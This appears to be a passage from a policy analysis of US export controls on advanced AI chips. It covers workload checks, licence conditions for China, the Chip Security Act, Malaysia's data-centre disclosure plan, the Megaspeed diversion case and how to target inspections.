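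A classifier that separates training from inference can't check whether chips are being used for a recommender, because recommenders also have to be trained. BIS would need to distinguish a recommender from other models, such as a language model. The error rates for chip counters and current probes are for a different task, so they don't show how well either method would make this distinction. Some newer recommenders use the same basic architecture as language models, which would make the two harder to tell apart by power draw.

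A signature check on the declared recommender seems more promising. The exemption applies only if the system is used exclusively for recommendations, so even an occasional night of language-model training would disqualify the system. This is one of the few parts of the rule where continuous monitoring would clearly be better than an annual visit.

Inspectors would need new recordings after software updates, and BIS would need job records or code to decide whether work that set off an alarm was exempt. The same approach could test other declared uses, for example if BIS licensed chips on condition that they run only inference.

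### Licences for chips sent to China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, covers chips exported to China itself. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for these exports, but it now considers applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, including the H200.

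Several conditions concern remote users. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or have a parent company there. The exporter must also confirm that no military user will get remote access, and describe how the buyer checks its customers. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement before giving model weights trained on them to anyone the application didn't name.

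Other conditions concern the hardware. A US laboratory has to test a sample of chips from each shipment, and total exports of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the capacity sold for use in the United States. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter declared, but it can't determine how the buyer uses it.

The condition on model weights would be especially hard to check. Power readings might show that a chip in Shanghai had trained a model, but not who received the weights. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of an application by any method it considers appropriate. That could in principle include telemetry, though China is unlikely to cooperate, given its objections to monitoring features in Nvidia's chips.

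Far more chips are involved than under the remote access rule. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If Tencent's chips were all H200s and worked as one cluster, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. If sales resume, the case for detecting large training runs would be stronger for these buyers than for a Malaysian data centre with 800 chips. But the January rule sets no limit on the size of a run, so detecting a large one would not reveal a violation.

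### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking for advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on these chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS about problems such as disabled tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the bill would make the department study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

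The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last committee chair whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

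Eastland describes the current version as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Location tracking would have to produce evidence of where each chip is, whereas a weak form of inventory monitoring might be just a list that the operator fills in. The Commerce Department would presumably decide how much proof to require.

Either mechanism could expose a chip that had left Malaysia for China, but not a Chinese company renting the chip in Malaysia. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same package, has separate provisions on remote access. If Congress passes them, they could also settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority.

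### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia wants its own records of the chips that enter the country. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* reports that the government plans to ask companies building data centres for each site's operator, its location and the number of AI chips they will bring in. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) adds that operators will have to disclose their electricity use, and that they will have to declare only chips under US export controls. The government expects to put a data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

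Electricity use is a crude check on a declared number of chips. An H100 of the type used in most AI servers is rated at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. If the building draws half a megawatt for months, most of the chips are idle, not yet installed or gone. But if someone removes 2,000 chips and the rest run at full power, they draw 5.6 megawatts, the same as all 10,000 would at 80% of rated power.

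*Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, from Tom's Hardware, makes a similar criticism and concludes that reliable checks would need physical inventories or a way to track individual chips. Chips may also sit in storage for months before anyone installs them, so a low power reading alone isn't evidence of smuggling. Power data would be most useful for choosing which buildings to visit.

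For the US rule, information about customers would be more useful than power data, and Malaysia doesn't yet have it. Most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times. Companies that provide only a building, power and cooling may know little about who ultimately uses the chips inside. On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of buyers and told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

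### What would have exposed past diversions

The best-known suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces the company to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, set up in 2023. The New York Times alleged that Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips and made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation.

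Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. The same article cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese company Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer and had lent it money through subsidiaries.

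If chips went to China, a location check or a count at the data centre could have shown that they were missing. The landlord's records might not have listed each chip, because Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, was a tenant that brought its own servers. Malaysian investigators are looking for customs declarations. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Johari had seen no documents proving that tenants re-exported chips.

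If Megaspeed only rented chips to Chinese companies, the chips may never have moved, and even a perfect location tracker would have detected nothing wrong. Customer and billing records would show the rentals. It is harder to establish who controlled Megaspeed, because a shareholder register wouldn't reveal influence from a large loan or from Megaspeed's dependence on one customer. A workload classifier couldn't have resolved any of these allegations, though it might have shown what the chips were used for.

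Better sensors also wouldn't have sped up the response. dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* relays an official statement that the government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity through "proactive monitoring". BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025, the month Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of customers it wouldn't sell to. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts all exports to a company, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit.

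In the meantime, Speedmatrix reportedly received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the department of ignoring reports about the company, while the department says it followed proper procedure. In either case, the government had suspicions long before it acted.

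The Entity List decision doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted chips either. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof.

Asianet Newsable describes charges in March 2026 against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and an earlier case involving routes through Thailand and Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reports the arrest of a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth. Chips diverted before installation send no telemetry, so someone would have to detect their absence by comparing serial numbers on the sales records with those at the buyer's site.

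Insiders might provide evidence sooner. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give people 10–30% of the fines collected if their information leads to a successful case. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An employee who packed the servers or signed a false declaration may know things no sensor records, such as who gave the order.

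### Choosing where to inspect

Little public information exists on how many AI data centres BIS can inspect in a year. A rough calculation suggests that the visits alone would need few people. Malaysia has at least 55 data centres in operation and 117 approved, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. If two inspectors spent a week at each of the 55, the visits would take 110 weeks of staff time, or two to three full-time inspectors for a year. Visiting all 117 would take about five inspectors. Tracing the owners of every tenant and customer would probably take much longer, and BIS would need the host government's cooperation, as it had from Singapore for the Megaspeed visit.

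A statistical model could help BIS decide which shipments to check first. It might give a shipment a higher risk score if the buyer is a new company, the order is unusually large for that buyer, the declared site draws too little power for the chips it is supposed to hold, or many of the chips have stopped reporting. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 shipments are diverted and BIS can check 100. Random checks would find about two diversions. If the 100 shipments with the highest scores included half of the diversions, checking them would find ten. The other 90 checks would find nothing wrong, and ten diversions would go undetected.

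It isn't publicly known whether BIS uses such a model for AI chips. The "proactive monitoring" that identified Megaspeed could have been a statistical system, an analyst reading trade records or a tip. The official statement doesn't explain the term, so it isn't evidence that predictive targeting works.

A model would also have few confirmed cases to learn from. The same statement reports 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. A model trained on the smugglers investigators found would tend to flag similar ones. BIS could reduce this problem by choosing some sites at random, say 20 of every 100 checks, and using the results to estimate how much the model misses.

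The new monthly reports would give a predictive model useful data on sales to the five newly controlled countries, but only for recipients with a US headquarters or parent, which BIS evidently considers less risky. For other buyers in those countries, BIS would have licence applications. In countries without a general licence requirement, BIS might receive neither reports nor applications, and would depend more on exporters' own checks.

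### Would monitoring make wider exports safer?

The argument for wider exports is that if a government can find out what happens to the chips, it can approve a sale it would otherwise refuse. US policy already includes such exchanges. In January BIS relaxed its presumption of refusal for some chips in return for information about remote users, and in November it exempted US companies from a new licence requirement in return for monthly reports.

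How much these conditions reduce risk depends on whether they address the specific concern. Regular chip counts and location checks could make it safer to supply a Malaysian data centre if the concern is smuggling, but they help very little if the concern is what a Chinese developer might train there, because they only show that the chips are still in Malaysia. BIS would also have to be able to respond to any problems it found, and refusing further sales doesn't recover chips already delivered.

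One objection is cost, which Hoefer expects to fall mostly on responsible US companies. Chip sellers now also have to investigate their customers' customers, and a small cloud company may have no staff for this. However, the expense looks modest for large sites. A data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP has at least about $20 million worth of chips, and it already needs customer and inventory records to run its business. Continuous readings from every chip would be much harder to justify, since they provide little of the information the rule requires.

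Evasion is a more serious problem. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary, set up a company with no visible Chinese owner, or divide its rentals among unlinked sites. The November rule addresses the first two by covering indirect access and requiring information about control as well as ownership, but exporters still depend on what data centres and their customers disclose. Technical checks can make physical smuggling harder while encouraging companies to rent through fronts instead. BIS would therefore benefit more from combining a few sources, such as serial numbers, bank records and tips from staff, than from making any one of them more precise.

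Industry groups have also objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia weakened that objection when it decided to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds, although the software hasn't been publicly tested against operators who try to fool it.

US surveillance of chips may also lead customers and governments to stop trusting them and buy from Chinese suppliers instead. China's complaints about Nvidia show that the concern is real, but Malaysia's position is more mixed. Johari has said that operators who want US chips must comply with US rules, and has asked Washington for more information. Sharing import records with Malaysian officials and letting them carry out routine inspections would give Malaysia something useful in return. It would also mean that the first check is done by people who can enter the building and hold the chips at customs.
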